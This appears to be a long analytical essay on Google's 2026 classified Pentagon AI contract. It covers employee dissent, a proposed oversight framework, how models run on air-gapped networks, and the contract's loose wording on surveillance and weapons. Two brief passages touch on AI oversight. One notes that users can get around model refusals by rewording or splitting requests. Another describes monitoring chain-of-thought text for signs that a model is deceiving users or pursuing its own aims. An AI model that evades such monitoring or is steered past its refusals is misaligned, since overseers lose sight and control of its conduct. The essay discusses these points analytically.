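On 11 February, before the ultimatum, Google told the government that it was withdrawing from a $100 million Pentagon prize contest in which it had already advanced. The entrants were developing software to let a commander direct a swarm of autonomous drones by voice, turning a spoken word such as "left" into digital instructions for the aircraft.

Google attributed the withdrawal to a lack of "resourcing". In late April, as news of the classified deal was breaking, Bloomberg reported that internal records it had reviewed showed the withdrawal followed an ethics review. Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal* gives the same account. Both explanations can be true, since a company with ethical doubts about a project may decline to assign people to it. The records are stronger evidence that the review came first than that it caused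 the withdrawal, but Google's explanation looks incomplete without the review.

Google's own review process is the more likely cause of the decision. Protest over the Pentagon's new terms cannot have caused it, because that protest began about two weeks later. The review process could evidently still lead Google to drop a weapons-related project a year after the company had deleted its list of forbidden applications. The contest was an easy case for reviewers because the software had a single, known military purpose, whereas a general-purpose model on a classified network gives them much less to examine.

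### Turner's plan

Most of what outsiders know about the dissent inside Google that spring comes from Turner. The New York Times also reported on the petition he organised, and the legal brief he helped to promote is public. He is the only source for his private conversations with executives, the size of the petition and the fate of his proposal.

Turner's campaign began with a different government customer, the Department of Homeland Security. In January the department's officers shot and killed two people, and Turner objected to Google selling cloud services to the parts of the department involved. He doubted that the usual forms of protest would work. Google had already ignored a large petition about those contracts, and he thought the company could withstand a sit-in, a strike or even the loss of a hundred engineers. AI research depends heavily on a few people who are very hard to replace,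 so he looked for one of them and chose Dean, who had publicly called one of the killings "absolutely shameful".

According to Turner, he wrote to Dean on 9 February, and Dean suggested emailing Pichai, Hassabis and Kurian. None of the three replied. Turner then asked Dean for a meeting, and Dean agreed to have lunch with him some weeks later.

The ultimatum to Anthropic changed the campaign's aim. Turner read about it on 25 February at a Paris conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. The non-profit's chair was Stuart Russell, a computer scientist known for opposing autonomous weapons. Turner wanted prominent researchers to support Anthropic publicly, hoping this would strengthen Google's resolve. By Turner's account, Russell agreed on stage to seek a statement from the association and promised a poll of its members, but neither followed. He says the association's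 director gave him several reasons, including a lack of time before the Friday deadline.

### The petition, the open letter and the brief

On 26 February Turner posted a message in a DeepMind discussion channel, urging Google and the rest of the field to "stand strong with Anthropic". He cited press reports that Google was close to accepting "all lawful use" of Gemini for classified work and had already accepted similar terms for unclassified work. He argued that the word "lawful" offered little reassurance, because the Pentagon had claimed that its deadly strikes on boats off Venezuela were legal and the law allowed a great deal of AI-assisted surveillance. More than 125 colleagues reacted with a heart. Turner noted their names and wrote to them privately, because he understood that Google discouraged organising in large internal channels.

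He was gathering signatures for a petition asking Dean to use his influence against a deal without limits like Anthropic's. About 250 people at DeepMind and Google's research division signed within a day or two, he says. The petition's request on surveillance covered only Americans, as Anthropic's position did. Turner came to regret this as too modest.

Addressing the petition to Dean was unusual. The staff who opposed Maven in 2018 had written to Pichai, and the DeepMind staff who protested in 2024 had written to their laboratory's leaders. Dean did not negotiate with the Pentagon and could not cancel a contract, but he had standing with Pichai, had a central role in building Gemini and had personally promised not to support lethal autonomous weapons. Turner hoped the petition would make Dean feel responsible for the outcome and show him that he had support.

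Other Google employees joined OpenAI staff in signing an open letter that backed Anthropic's position. Tillipman reports hundreds of signatories from the two companies, which were among those that stood to gain most from Anthropic's exclusion. She credits the letter and a user boycott, which helped make Claude the most downloaded app in Apple's store, with pushing OpenAI to amend its Pentagon agreement. Altman announced the changes by 2 March, three days after the original deal. Google had not yet signed an agreement, and it made no comparable public concession in response to the letter.

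The most senior dissent came on 9 March, when Dean signed an amicus brief, a filing in which people outside a lawsuit give the court their view. The non-profit Protect Democracy had organised the brief among AI specialists to support Anthropic's case against the Pentagon. According to Turner, the signatories said that Anthropic's technical and policy concerns were legitimate, although they worked for its competitors. Eighteen people from DeepMind signed, and Turner says he recruited eight of them and asked Dean to join.

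Dean's signature carried more weight than the others because he was one of Google's top executives and the company had kept silent about the dispute. He had also said on social media that he opposed using AI for lethal autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. But a person could believe that the government had no right to punish Anthropic for refusing and still think that Google should accept the Pentagon's terms.

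Turner also sent several memos to Google's lawyers, suggesting that the company file its own brief. He argued that if the label on Anthropic stood, the government could make the same threat to Google in every later negotiation. Microsoft filed a brief in support of Anthropic, but Google did not.

### Doubts at the Pentagon

On 18 March the New York Times reported, in *Google Sits Pretty as A.I. Rivals Compete for Pentagon Favor*, that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google. Two people familiar with the discussions traced this to 2018, when Google gave up Maven after its staff protested. A former official said the amicus brief had added to the concern. Some members of the administration feared that Google might agree to broad use of its AI and then back out.

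This is the best evidence that the dissent of February and March mattered to anyone with power over the deal. The staff had wanted to persuade Google's leaders that the terms were wrong, but the officials worried that Google would be an unreliable supplier whatever its leaders had signed. Hegseth had just told Anthropic that no supplier would hold a veto over the Pentagon, and Google's workforce had once come close to exercising one.

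Turner believes his work contributed to the hesitation, because he had recruited Dean and nearly half of the Google signatories to the brief. That is plausible, but the report rests on anonymous sources, who said the brief reinforced an older doubt. The wariness was also limited, since Michael had announced the plan for Google's agents earlier that month. Meanwhile, the label on Anthropic had given the Pentagon a reason to find more suppliers. According to a Washington Post report cited by Tillipman, commanders depended so heavily on Claude that the administration was prepared to use government powers to keep it until a replacement was ready. Google and the Pentagon signed an agreement less than six weeks after the Times article.

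Turner says that throughout March, senior managers at Google told him the company's leaders shared his concerns and would not accept an "all lawful use" deal. He replied with a memo predicting that they would. He noted that Google held many government contracts and faced antitrust cases in which the administration could make trouble for it. He added that the company had already given way over smaller matters and weakened its AI Principles. The managers were not persuaded, but Google soon accepted such a deal.

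### A proposal for red lines and a review body

Turner expected that if Dean confronted Pichai, Pichai would ask what Dean wanted instead. A vague answer could produce a contract that only looked better, so in March Turner drafted a 25-page alternative in his own time. He later published a generic version, *A Red Line and Oversight Framework for Government AI Contracts*, which refers to "The Company" and may differ in detail from the one he circulated at Google. Turner says experts in military and surveillance law praised the proposal, but he does not name them.

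The Framework has two red lines, which Turner calls Standards. Under the first, Google's AI could not be part of a system that selects and attacks targets unless a person exercised "appropriate human control" over each attack. An identifiable person would have to judge each attack independently, considering the target and the danger to civilians. If software recommended targets too quickly, or in numbers too large, for an officer to assess each one properly, the system would break the rule even though the officer launched the attack. Turner exempted defences against incoming missiles, as well as logistics and research that did not involve live targets.

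The second red line would bar the use of Google's AI to turn bulk data into profiles or risk scores of individuals whom investigators had not already identified for specific reasons. This included data that an agency had bought from a commercial broker. For anyone in the United States, and for Americans anywhere, a judge would also have to approve the analysis. Foreigners abroad would have weaker protection, with exceptions for authorised operations against specific individuals and for work in war zones that helped soldiers tell fighters from civilians. Turner had learned from the petition, and his proposal no longer left foreigners out.

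Rules of this kind are worth little if the supplier cannot tell whether the customer obeys them. Turner therefore tied the permitted uses to how much Google could observe:

- On Google's own cloud, or on a customer's machines connected to Google, the company could monitor use and suspend service within 72 hours if it had good reason to suspect a violation. Work that came near either red line could run only there.
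- On air-gapped networks, where Google could do neither, it would supply only narrow models for tasks such as translation or predicting when a vehicle needs repair. Its researchers would first remove the models' other abilities as far as they could, and the licences would expire after 12 months.

Turner's rules were much stricter than anything Anthropic had asked for. Anthropic supplied a general-purpose model that it could not monitor and relied on the Pentagon's promise to respect two limits. Under Turner's rules, Google could not have put an ordinary version of Gemini on an air-gapped network.

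A seven-member review body would apply the red lines. Four members would come from AI research, two would come from the teams that sold to or served government customers, and one would be an outsider, such as an expert on the law of war. The chief scientist, then Dean, would appoint them. Two or three would hold top secret clearance so they could examine classified contracts on behalf of the others.

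The body would review a contract before signature only if the work might involve targeting or profiling. Most other contracts would go ahead at once and face a check within 15 business days. Turner said he had capped delays at ten days to address the likely objection from Google's sales staff. In the published text, however, the body has ten business days and may extend that by another ten, so a difficult contract could wait four weeks.

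Even then, the body could not block a contract. If it found that a contract broke a red line, the chief scientist or chief executive would have to fix the problem or explain in writing why Google was going ahead anyway. Google would also tell all its AI staff, in a yearly transparency report, how many times its leaders had overruled the body. An employee could ask whether leaders had overruled the body on the employee's own project and, if so, refuse to keep working on it.

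Turner wanted to stop Google from dropping these arrangements as quietly as it had dropped its 2018 promises. Under the Framework, anyone who wanted to change or abolish the review body would have to give the AI staff 30 days' notice and tell them which objections were unresolved. If the chief scientist left, as Dean did in August, the body's chair would take over that role.

The design had two weaknesses. It relied on embarrassment inside the company, but Google's leaders had shown in 2024 that they could tolerate open disapproval from some of their staff. It was also incompatible with the January memo. Hegseth wanted models free of suppliers' restrictions, while Turner wanted Google to reject "all lawful use" as a standard and to see the government's legal reasoning before agreeing to sensitive uses. Turner accepts that the Pentagon would have refused, but argues that Google could then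 have walked away, and that an earlier show of independence might have led to a common position with OpenAI and Anthropic.

### What became of the proposal

Turner is the only source for what happened next. He took the document to his lunch with Dean in Mountain View on 17 March and suggested that Dean lead the review body, but Dean did not take up the idea. Turner has not disclosed what else they discussed, but he had hoped that Dean would threaten to resign if Google accepted the Pentagon's terms. Turner guesses that Dean never did, because Turner would have expected such a threat to win at least some binding limits in the contract. The guess is reasonable but far from proof, since Pichai could have heard the threat and signed anyway.

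After a week of trying to move the proposal up through his managers, Turner sent it directly to Hassabis on 1 April. Hassabis told him to have two senior members of DeepMind's policy staff evaluate it. They did not answer at first, and when Turner reminded them, one referred him to more junior colleagues. Those colleagues seemed enthusiastic when he spoke to them about a week later, but warned that a response would take months.

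Turner went back to the senior staff and pointed out that the January memo gave the Pentagon only until 8 July to bring its contracts into line. He asked them to decide whether Hassabis should look at the proposal again, and offered to fly from San Francisco to London to answer questions. He acknowledges that there may have been a legitimate complication he did not know about. The senior staff had still not replied when Google signed on 27 April.

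## The letter of 27 April 2026: its text, its signatories and its argument

While Turner waited for an answer from DeepMind's policy staff, others at the laboratory organised a letter to Pichai with a much simpler request. They were responding to a report earlier in April by the technology news site The Information that Google and the Pentagon were discussing the use of Gemini in classified settings. The proposed terms would let the Pentagon use the model for all lawful purposes, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hundreds of Google employees sign letter urging CEO to reject US military* (2026).

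Michael had already publicly confirmed in March that Google and the Pentagon were discussing Gemini agents for classified cloud systems, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. The probable terms were the news, because Anthropic had lost its government business two months earlier for rejecting them. Google had told its employees so little that the signatories had to cite The Information's report in their letter. A DeepMind researcher later complained to Nolan that the company had never clearly informed staff that it was negotiating.

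The organisers told AFP that Google had proposed contract language to keep Gemini out of domestic mass surveillance and out of autonomous weapons that lacked appropriate human control, while the Pentagon was pressing for "all lawful uses". Google's proposal was close to the two limits Anthropic had defended. The staff could have urged Pichai to hold out for it, much as the February petition had urged Dean to oppose a deal without such limits. They asked instead for a complete refusal because they did not think anyone could enforce such language on a classified network.

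### What the signatories wrote

The signatories opened the letter by saying they were deeply concerned about the negotiations. They wrote that, as people who worked on AI, they knew these systems "can centralize power" and make mistakes. They felt that working so closely with the technology made them responsible for exposing and preventing its most dangerous uses. In the passage that CBS News quotes, they based their request to refuse classified workloads on that responsibility.

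The signatories wanted AI to benefit humanity and feared "inhumane or extremely harmful" uses of it. They gave lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance as examples but said their concern went beyond these two. They argued that Google could only guarantee that it did not become associated with such harms by rejecting all classified workloads: "Otherwise, such uses may occur without our knowledge or the power to stop ..."

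The signatories also wrote that misuse of the technology they were helping to build was already costing lives and endangering civil liberties, at home and abroad. The Washington Post noted that they did not specify which technology. They warned Pichai that the wrong decision would do "irreparable damage" to Google's reputation, business and role in the world. *Google staff urge chief executive to block US military AI use* (2026), a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times, says they closed by writing that Google's history showed its leaders could choose well when the stakes were high. They were probably thinking of Project Maven, because one of the people involved told the newspaper that the 2018 protest against it had inspired them.

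Anthropic had asked for two prohibitions, and the one on surveillance protected only Americans. The April signatories were worried about an open-ended list of harms to people anywhere, and they wanted Google to refuse all work on classified networks rather than prohibit particular uses. Their rule would have barred Google from translating a secret document for a peace negotiation as well as from helping to select targets.

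The staff may not have meant their request to be permanent. In The Next Web's quotation, the sentence about the only way to guarantee Google's innocence begins with "Currently", which the Post and The Irish Times leave out. One organiser told AFP that Google's leaders must reject classified workloads entirely "for now". The staff seem to have left room for classified work if someone found a way to supervise it, though they did not describe what would satisfy them.

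Decrypt, a news site, reported further demands: a moratorium, disclosure of Google's existing Pentagon contracts, and a standing ethics board that included employees. Quartz's *600 Google employees are urging CEO Sundar Pichai to block classified Pentagon* (2026) repeats the last two but takes its account from Decrypt, so it does not confirm them independently. Bloomberg and The Washington Post had copies of the letter, but their published quotations include none of these demands. The sentence CBS News quotes contains only one request.

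The extra demands were therefore probably not in the letter. "Moratorium" could be a loose description of a refusal "for now". The other two demands resemble those in the DeepMind letter of 2024, whose signatories asked for an investigation of military customers and a new body to keep DeepMind's technology from those customers. Decrypt may have confused the two letters, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

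### Who signed

Two people involved in the letter told the Financial Times that DeepMind staff coordinated it. About two-fifths of the signatories worked in Google's AI division and a similar share in Google Cloud, with the rest spread across Alphabet. The Cloud signatures matter because that division sells AI to the Pentagon and its engineers help install and maintain what it sells. The DeepMind protesters of 2024 had complained about decisions made in Cloud, but this time Cloud employees were a large part of the protest.

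The Financial Times reported that the signatories included more than 18 principals, directors and vice-presidents. The organisers told AFP in a statement that more than 20 directors, senior directors and vice-presidents had signed, which is probably a later count. Most of their names are not public, so outsiders cannot tell how much influence they had over Google's dealings with the Pentagon.

About two-thirds of the signatories agreed to be named. The others feared retaliation, according to The Next Web. Google had fired employees in 2024 after protests that included occupying an executive's office, though signing a letter is a much milder act. The anonymous signatures also make the total harder to check, since outsiders must rely on the organisers' count for about a third of it.

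Sofia Liguori, an AI research engineer at DeepMind in Britain, used her own name. She told Bloomberg that management had mostly answered workers' concerns by encouraging them to trust the company's leaders to sign good contracts. Biddle (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that she resigned in October over Google's military work.

News outlets gave different totals on the day of delivery. The Irish Times reported more than 560 signatures, Bloomberg more than 580, SiliconANGLE about 600, and AFP and The Washington Post more than 600. The totals most likely differ because the list was still growing. People kept signing after Google made the deal, and the total had reached around 1,000 by 4 May, according to the DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan. That researcher, who is anonymous, is the only source for the last figure.

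Some reports gave a total of 950 signatures, which could be a count of the April letter taken between 27 April and 4 May, or could come from the open letter that Google and OpenAI staff signed in February in support of Anthropic. The Next Web reports roughly 900 signatures on the February letter, about 800 from Google and 100 from OpenAI. Any report that gives 950 for the morning of 27 April, or says the signatories asked Google to adopt Anthropic's limits, has probably confused the two letters.

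One organiser told the Financial Times that there was "almost total consensus against the programme in DeepMind", but the signatures do not establish this. Two-fifths of 560 is about 225 people, and DeepMind had roughly 4,000 employees in 2024, judging by TIME's report that nearly 200 signatures represented 5% of its staff. On those figures, about 6% of DeepMind's staff had signed by the time the letter was delivered. The other 94% did not necessarily support the deal, because some employees did not know about the letter, according to Nolan's source.

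### A few hours before the signing

Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) is time-stamped 4:10 p.m. UTC on 27 April, which was 12:10 p.m. in Washington and 9:10 a.m. in California. The person who told Bloomberg that Google signed the contract at 4 p.m. did not specify a time zone. Google signed a little under four hours after the letter became public if that was Washington time, or a little under seven hours after if it was California time.

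The letter was published less than a working day before Google signed the deal. Google and the Pentagon had been negotiating since at least March and had almost certainly agreed on most of the deal's text by that morning. The letter could have stopped the deal only if Pichai had been willing to abandon it at the last moment. No public evidence shows that he considered doing so, or that Google hurried to sign because of the protest.

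The staff did not know how late their letter came. Turner had heard rumours over the weekend and signed it. He writes in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that he learned of the contract at 11:45 that night from a Signal group chat, and that Google never announced it internally.

### The argument

The signatories did not set out their reasoning as a formal argument, but their letter and the organisers' statements amount to one:

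1. Some military uses of Google's AI would be gravely harmful.
2. On classified networks, Google could neither see these uses nor stop them.
3. Promises in a contract cannot make up for that.
4. Google can therefore guarantee that it has no part in such harms only by refusing classified work.

Few people would deny that some military uses of AI would be gravely harmful. An organiser gave AFP the examples of profiling individuals and targeting innocent civilians. Another campaigner told the Financial Times that AI-powered surveillance directly threatened Americans' civil liberties, and pointed to the use of AI to support authoritarian rule in China. A model could also ruin an innocent person's life by confusing two people with the same name while compiling a watch list, even if everyone involved was trying to obey the law.

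The staff also had recent reasons to doubt that the word "lawful" would exclude the worst cases. Earlier that month President Trump had threatened to bomb "every" bridge and power plant in Iran, and experts told The Washington Post that doing so would violate international law. Experts had also questioned the legality of the boat strikes that Turner cited in February. If the government's lawyers decide what is lawful, a supplier that has agreed to any lawful use has little ground to object.

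Critics could fairly reply that much classified work is harmless or useful, such as translation, vehicle maintenance and defence against cyberattacks. In the passages that news outlets have published, the signatories do not weigh what the military would lose if Google refused. Their argument requires only that some uses would be very bad and that Google could not separate them from the rest. Whether Google could separate them depends on how a model runs on a classified network.

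### How a model reaches a classified network

When an ordinary business uses Gemini through an API, its requests travel over the internet to Google's data centres, where software can scan them for signs of abuse as they arrive. If a customer seems to be planning an attack or breaking the terms of use in some other way, Google can investigate and close the account.

Turner recalls managers reassuring worried staff that the Pentagon was getting "only API access". He thinks this was misleading because it suggested that Google would supervise the requests in the usual way. Google has not described the arrangement in detail. Turner guesses that the company places servers inside the military's own secure systems, offering a local API with no connection back to Google. That would fit the isolation that secret networks require, and the air-gapped version of its cloud that Google already had approval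 to run.

An installation of this kind generally works as follows:

1. The supplier or a contractor sets up servers with AI chips in a guarded data centre, often on government premises. The servers have no link to the public internet.
2. The supplier hands over a copy of the model, which consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights, and the software that runs it. Staff bring the copy in on a storage device or through a link that carries data only inwards, after security officers have checked it.
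3. The model runs on the local servers behind a local API. When an officer asks it to compare two intelligence reports, the question goes from the officer's computer to a server on the same network, and the answer comes back the same way.
4. The system may record the questions and answers in a log. Because the log contains secrets, the customer stores it and decides who may read it.
5. The engineers who maintain the system need security clearances, and they may see only the information their job requires. Some of them may work for the supplier, but they may not tell colleagues who lack clearance what they have seen.

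The last two steps are the most important for the signatories' argument. A cleared Google engineer repairing a server might notice that a unit was using Gemini to rank people for surveillance. The engineer could report a suspected crime to an inspector general, an official who investigates misconduct inside a government department, but could not describe it to Google's ethics reviewers unless they too had clearance and a recognised need to know. One employee could therefore know about a use that the company as a whole did not. If the use was legal, there might be no misconduct to report, however strongly Google's staff would have objected.

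Anthropic's experience supports the signatories on this point. Claude was already running on classified networks when the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). The military's targeting software, Maven Smart System, reportedly ran Claude at the time. In June, The Next Web reported that Amodei had said a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

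His statement shows how little a supplier may be able to find out, even when a disaster has drawn worldwide attention and its chief executive has every reason to ask. Routine uses that nobody outside the military hears about would be even harder to trace. The statement does not show that Claude contributed to the deaths. The comparison with Google is also limited, because Palantir had built Claude into the Maven software, so another company stood between Anthropic and the users. But Google was also offering an API, so a targeting program could send requests to Gemini just as Maven sent them to Claude.

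Liguori also told Bloomberg that she found the agents Google was planning to supply particularly worrying because of how independently they can act. An agent given a general instruction, such as to find everyone connected with a suspect, may search several databases, write a program to combine the results and draw up a list before a person looks at any of it. On a classified network, Google would see none of these steps, and the officer who gave the instruction might see only the final list.

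Turner adds a concern about the safety of the model. Advanced models often write out their reasoning as they work, in text called a chain of thought. Google's safety plans discuss monitoring this text for signs that a model is deceiving its users or pursuing aims of its own. On an isolated network, trained people with clearance would have to do the monitoring, and Turner expects that by default the military will not have them. This gap is easier to close than the one the signatories described, since the Pentagon could train its own specialists without giving Google access to its secrets.

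### What a supplier could still control

The signatories were on weaker ground when they wrote that Google would have no power to stop harmful uses. A supplier makes many choices before it delivers a model, and some of them last:

- It can train the model to refuse certain requests, and the refusals continue to work after the model has crossed the air gap.
- It can supply only a narrow model, as Turner proposed. A program that can do nothing except translate cannot plan a strike.
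- It can limit the licence to a fixed period and decide whether to send newer versions.
- It can provide cleared engineers or withdraw them.

All these controls have limits. A determined user can often get around a refusal by rewording a request or splitting it into parts that look innocent. A request to list the vehicles in a set of photographs, for example, does not reveal whether the user plans to count them or destroy them. Training Gemini to refuse every such request would make it useless for ordinary military work. Google also agreed in its contract to adjust filters at the government's request.

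Updates give a supplier more bargaining power, because Hegseth wanted new models quickly and old versions soon become outdated. But an installed model keeps working if its maker stops sending updates. To prevent further use, the supplier would need the customer's cooperation or an expiry date built into the software. The Pentagon would be unlikely to welcome a hidden off switch, since it had accused Anthropic of keeping secret access to Claude.

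Refusing an update or withdrawing engineers would also affect every user of the system, so Google could not use these measures to stop a surveillance project without disrupting a translation service. Because it could not see what happened on the network, it would not know when to use them either. The signatories were therefore right that Google could not detect and stop a particular harmful use. If they meant that a supplier loses all influence once its model is on a classified network, they were wrong, because Google could make some kinds of harm harder before delivery and threaten to end the relationship afterwards.

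### Whether a contract can replace sight

The organisers did not trust contract terms to solve the problem. They told AFP that the safeguards Google had proposed were unenforceable in practice, because Pentagon policy barred outsiders from imposing controls on its AI systems. Harici's *Google employees urge CEO Pichai to reject classified Pentagon AI contract* similarly reports an organiser saying that the Pentagon specifically prohibited certain technical protections. They were probably referring to Hegseth's January memo.

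A promise has some value even if the supplier cannot check that it is kept. Military lawyers read contracts, and an officer who knows that a use breaches one has a reason to refuse an order or ask a superior for guidance. Inspectors general and congressional committees can examine secret programmes, and a leak may reveal a breach years later. Companies also rely on such promises in ordinary business when a customer could misuse a product without their knowledge.

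The Pentagon's conduct suggests that such wording has some effect. Anthropic could not check whether the Pentagon respected its two written limits, yet Hegseth blacklisted the company for refusing to give them up. He may have cared less about any particular use than about the principle that no supplier should have a veto over military operations. But the dispute would have been strange if everyone had thought the two clauses had no effect.

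A clause can have this effect only if it binds the customer and someone can discover a breach. Legal experts told Nolan that the contract Google signed contained language on surveillance and autonomous weapons that placed no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. Even members of Congress could not read the full text. The Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) told AI companies in July that nobody could assess their safeguards without seeing the contracts, which neither they nor the Pentagon had released. A stronger contract might have let independent auditors with security clearance examine the logs and report breaches.

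A binding clause backed by an auditor would reduce the risk of serious misuse but not eliminate it. The organisers' claim is therefore correct if Google needs certainty, but too strong if it needs only reasonable confidence. The difference mattered little in practice in April, because the Pentagon was insisting on terms that ruled out both strict limits and outside control.

### Whether refusal gives a guarantee

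The signatories used the word "guarantee" about Google's association with harm, not about the harm itself. Refusing would have kept Google from sharing responsibility for what the military did with AI in classified operations, but it would not have kept AI out of them, since OpenAI and xAI had already agreed to supply it. People who think a company should judge its actions only by their effect on the world will find this a weak reason. It may be decisive for those who believe it is wrong to help with a grave injustice even when somebody else would help instead.

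Even as a way for Google to avoid complicity, refusing classified AI work had gaps. Google would still have rented computers to the Pentagon for secret and top secret work under JWCC. Some of the surveillance the staff feared does not require secret information. Legal experts told Nolan that current law lets agencies analyse purchased personal data with AI, and an agency could do at least part of that work on an unclassified system. Google also publishes Gemma, a family of smaller models that anyone can download and run on their own network.

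The line between classified and unclassified work is also only a rough guide to what Google can see. Google workers had pointed out during the Nimbus dispute that the company saw little of how governments used even its ordinary cloud. A rule based strictly on visibility would have allowed only systems that Google could monitor and cut off. It might have excluded some unclassified work and allowed a narrow translation program on a secret network.

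Turner's proposal was a rule of this kind, and he did not think refusing all classified contracts was the right line to draw. He signed the letter because he thought it was better than having no line at all. By late April his own plan had stalled, and Google was about to accept terms that gave it no power over particular uses. A blanket refusal was the only alternative that hundreds of colleagues supported.

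Employees can also hold Google to a simple line against classified work more easily than to Turner's detailed rules, because they can find out fairly easily whether the company has crossed it. The press discovered the April contract quickly, but staff cannot find out whether an officer on a secret network has obeyed a rule about human judgement in targeting.

The demand for a guarantee is harder to defend as a general standard. Almost anything a technology company sells can contribute to serious harm, so Google would have to give up much of its business to meet that standard. Under its current AI Principles, the likely benefits need only substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks. Turner argues that the Pentagon contract fails even this test, because Google cannot weigh benefits against harms if it does not know what the military will use Gemini for.

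His objection is strong but incomplete. Google could estimate the balance from the kinds of work the Pentagon usually does, as an insurer estimates risks without knowing which house will burn down. But insurers use the claims they pay to correct their estimates. On an air-gapped network, Google would receive no comparable record of harm, so it could not find out if its first estimate was wrong.

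## The contract Google signed: what it permits and what it forbids

Neither Google nor the Pentagon has published the contract of 27 April. Most of what outsiders know about its wording comes from The Information, which broke the news, citing a person familiar with the matter. Other journalists later corroborated parts of its account. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) cites another source for "all lawful use". GigaLaw's *Google Contract Allows Pentagon to Use AI Tools for 'Lawful' Purposes*, an item in a legal news digest, attributes the phrase "any lawful governmental purpose" to people with knowledge of the deal. eWeek reported that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, confirmed the expansion of Google's work.

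Google has confirmed that it amended an existing contract. It told Reuters that it was providing API access to its "commercial models, including on Google infrastructure", under "industry-standard practices and terms", as quoted in Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*. The reference to infrastructure suggests that some of the work runs on Google's own machines, whereas Turner guessed that the servers were inside the military's secure systems. Both could be true if the work runs on more than one network. Google's published statements do not mention vetoes or filters, so the evidence for those clauses comes mainly from The Information's source.

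The Next Web's early report, *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*, described a deal with no exceptions for surveillance or weapons, but later articles quoted a sentence on both subjects. The leaked passages are short, and nobody outside the two parties knows how the contract defines its terms, how either side can end it or how they would settle a dispute. Any of these could change how a lawyer reads the leaked clauses.

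### "Any lawful government purpose"

This clause lets the Pentagon use Gemini for any lawful task, so Google cannot object that it did not have a particular task in mind when it signed. Google could in principle treat an unlawful use as a breach, but it would first have to learn of the use and then show that it broke the law. Tillipman points out that when the government acts, it is the first interpreter of the law and often the only one. A contractor that disagrees may wait months or years for a decision.

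The reported phrase refers to the government as a whole, while OpenAI's published clause gives permission to the Department of War. The drafters may have meant the same thing, but if not, the Pentagon might be able to run Gemini for another body, such as the Department of Homeland Security. Turner had already opposed that department's use of Google's cloud.

### Surveillance through purchased data

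Several laws protect Americans from surveillance by their own government. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 requires a special court's approval for much of the spying agencies do inside the country, and the USA Freedom Act of 2015 ended the bulk collection of Americans' phone records. One could conclude from these laws that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal, and OpenAI says the Pentagon takes this view.

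Legal experts told Nolan that a large gap lets the government buy personal data from commercial brokers and feed it to AI systems, which in practice amounts to mass surveillance. Many phone apps record where their users go and pass on the records, which brokers collect and sell to advertisers and other customers. These customers can include government agencies. An agency that buys the data has not intercepted a call or forced a company to hand over its files, so its lawyers can argue that no search has taken place.

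The Supreme Court ruled in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) that police generally need a warrant to obtain a suspect's location history from a phone company. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden in January 2021 that it did not think the ruling required a warrant for data it bought. Officials who do not count the analysis of purchased records as surveillance can therefore sincerely say that mass surveillance is illegal. A contract that permits every lawful purpose lets officials decide whether such analysis counts as surveillance.

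### What "should not be used for" means

The contract also has a sentence on the two uses that Anthropic had refused, which Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers* quotes. It states that Google does not intend its AI for either use and that the Pentagon "should not" use it for them. The sentence lists surveillance and weapons "(including target selection)", and ends "without appropriate human oversight and control".

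The contract uses "should not", whereas contracts normally create a duty with "shall not" or "will not". A customer that does something it "should not" do has acted against the supplier's wishes, but Charlie Bullock, a lawyer and senior research fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, told The Information that this would not be a breach of contract, according to The Decoder. If he is right, Google would have no grounds to claim damages or ask a court to stop the work.

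The sentence is loosely worded, even as a statement of wishes. The qualification at its end may apply to surveillance as well as weapons, in which case Google discourages mass surveillance only when nobody supervises it properly. Google's public statement on the deal uses the same word order and has the same ambiguity. The reference to target selection extends the sentence to software that only picks targets, which is not an autonomous weapon. But the qualification applies here too, so Gemini may suggest targets if a person's oversight is "appropriate".

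The leaked text does not define appropriate oversight. Amos Toh, of the Brennan Center for Justice at New York University, told The Information that the phrase does not necessarily require a person to be involved between the identification of a target and the order to fire. An officer might set the area and hours in which a weapon may attack, then watch the results on a screen. The Pentagon could call that oversight even though nobody had approved any individual attack.

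### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's own rules on autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the version that took effect on 25 January 2023, requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development begins and again before troops receive them, though the deputy defence secretary can waive this review if there is an urgent military need.

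The directive does not ban autonomous weapons. When the Pentagon released it, an official said it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, says US policy does not prohibit developing or using lethal autonomous weapons.

Officials sometimes describe a stricter rule than the directive contains. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes one as saying that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. That may describe what the military does, but the directive requires only judgement. A commander can exercise that judgement in advance by deciding when and where to release a weapon. The official added that responsibility for lawful use lies with the operator and the chain of command, "not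 within the software itself".

The directive gives Google limited protection. Violating department policy is not necessarily unlawful, so the Pentagon could depart from the directive and still be pursuing a "lawful government purpose". The leaked clauses also do not tie Google's contract to the 2023 version, so a looser directive could change what the Pentagon regards as appropriate oversight.

President Trump's June memorandum ordered a new version of the directive, due by 3 September. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* points out that the directive had never had a fixed revision schedule before. Just Security described the update as pending in late July, and no revised text seems to have appeared since. According to DefenseScoop (2026), the Pentagon has also disclosed little about how it applies the directive to specific weapons, so outsiders have little idea how restrictive the existing rules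 are in practice.

### No veto, and a duty to adjust the filters

The agreement also states that it "does not confer any right to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making". Without that sentence, Google would probably still have had no veto, but its lawyers might have claimed that the words on surveillance and weapons gave the company an implied right to step in.

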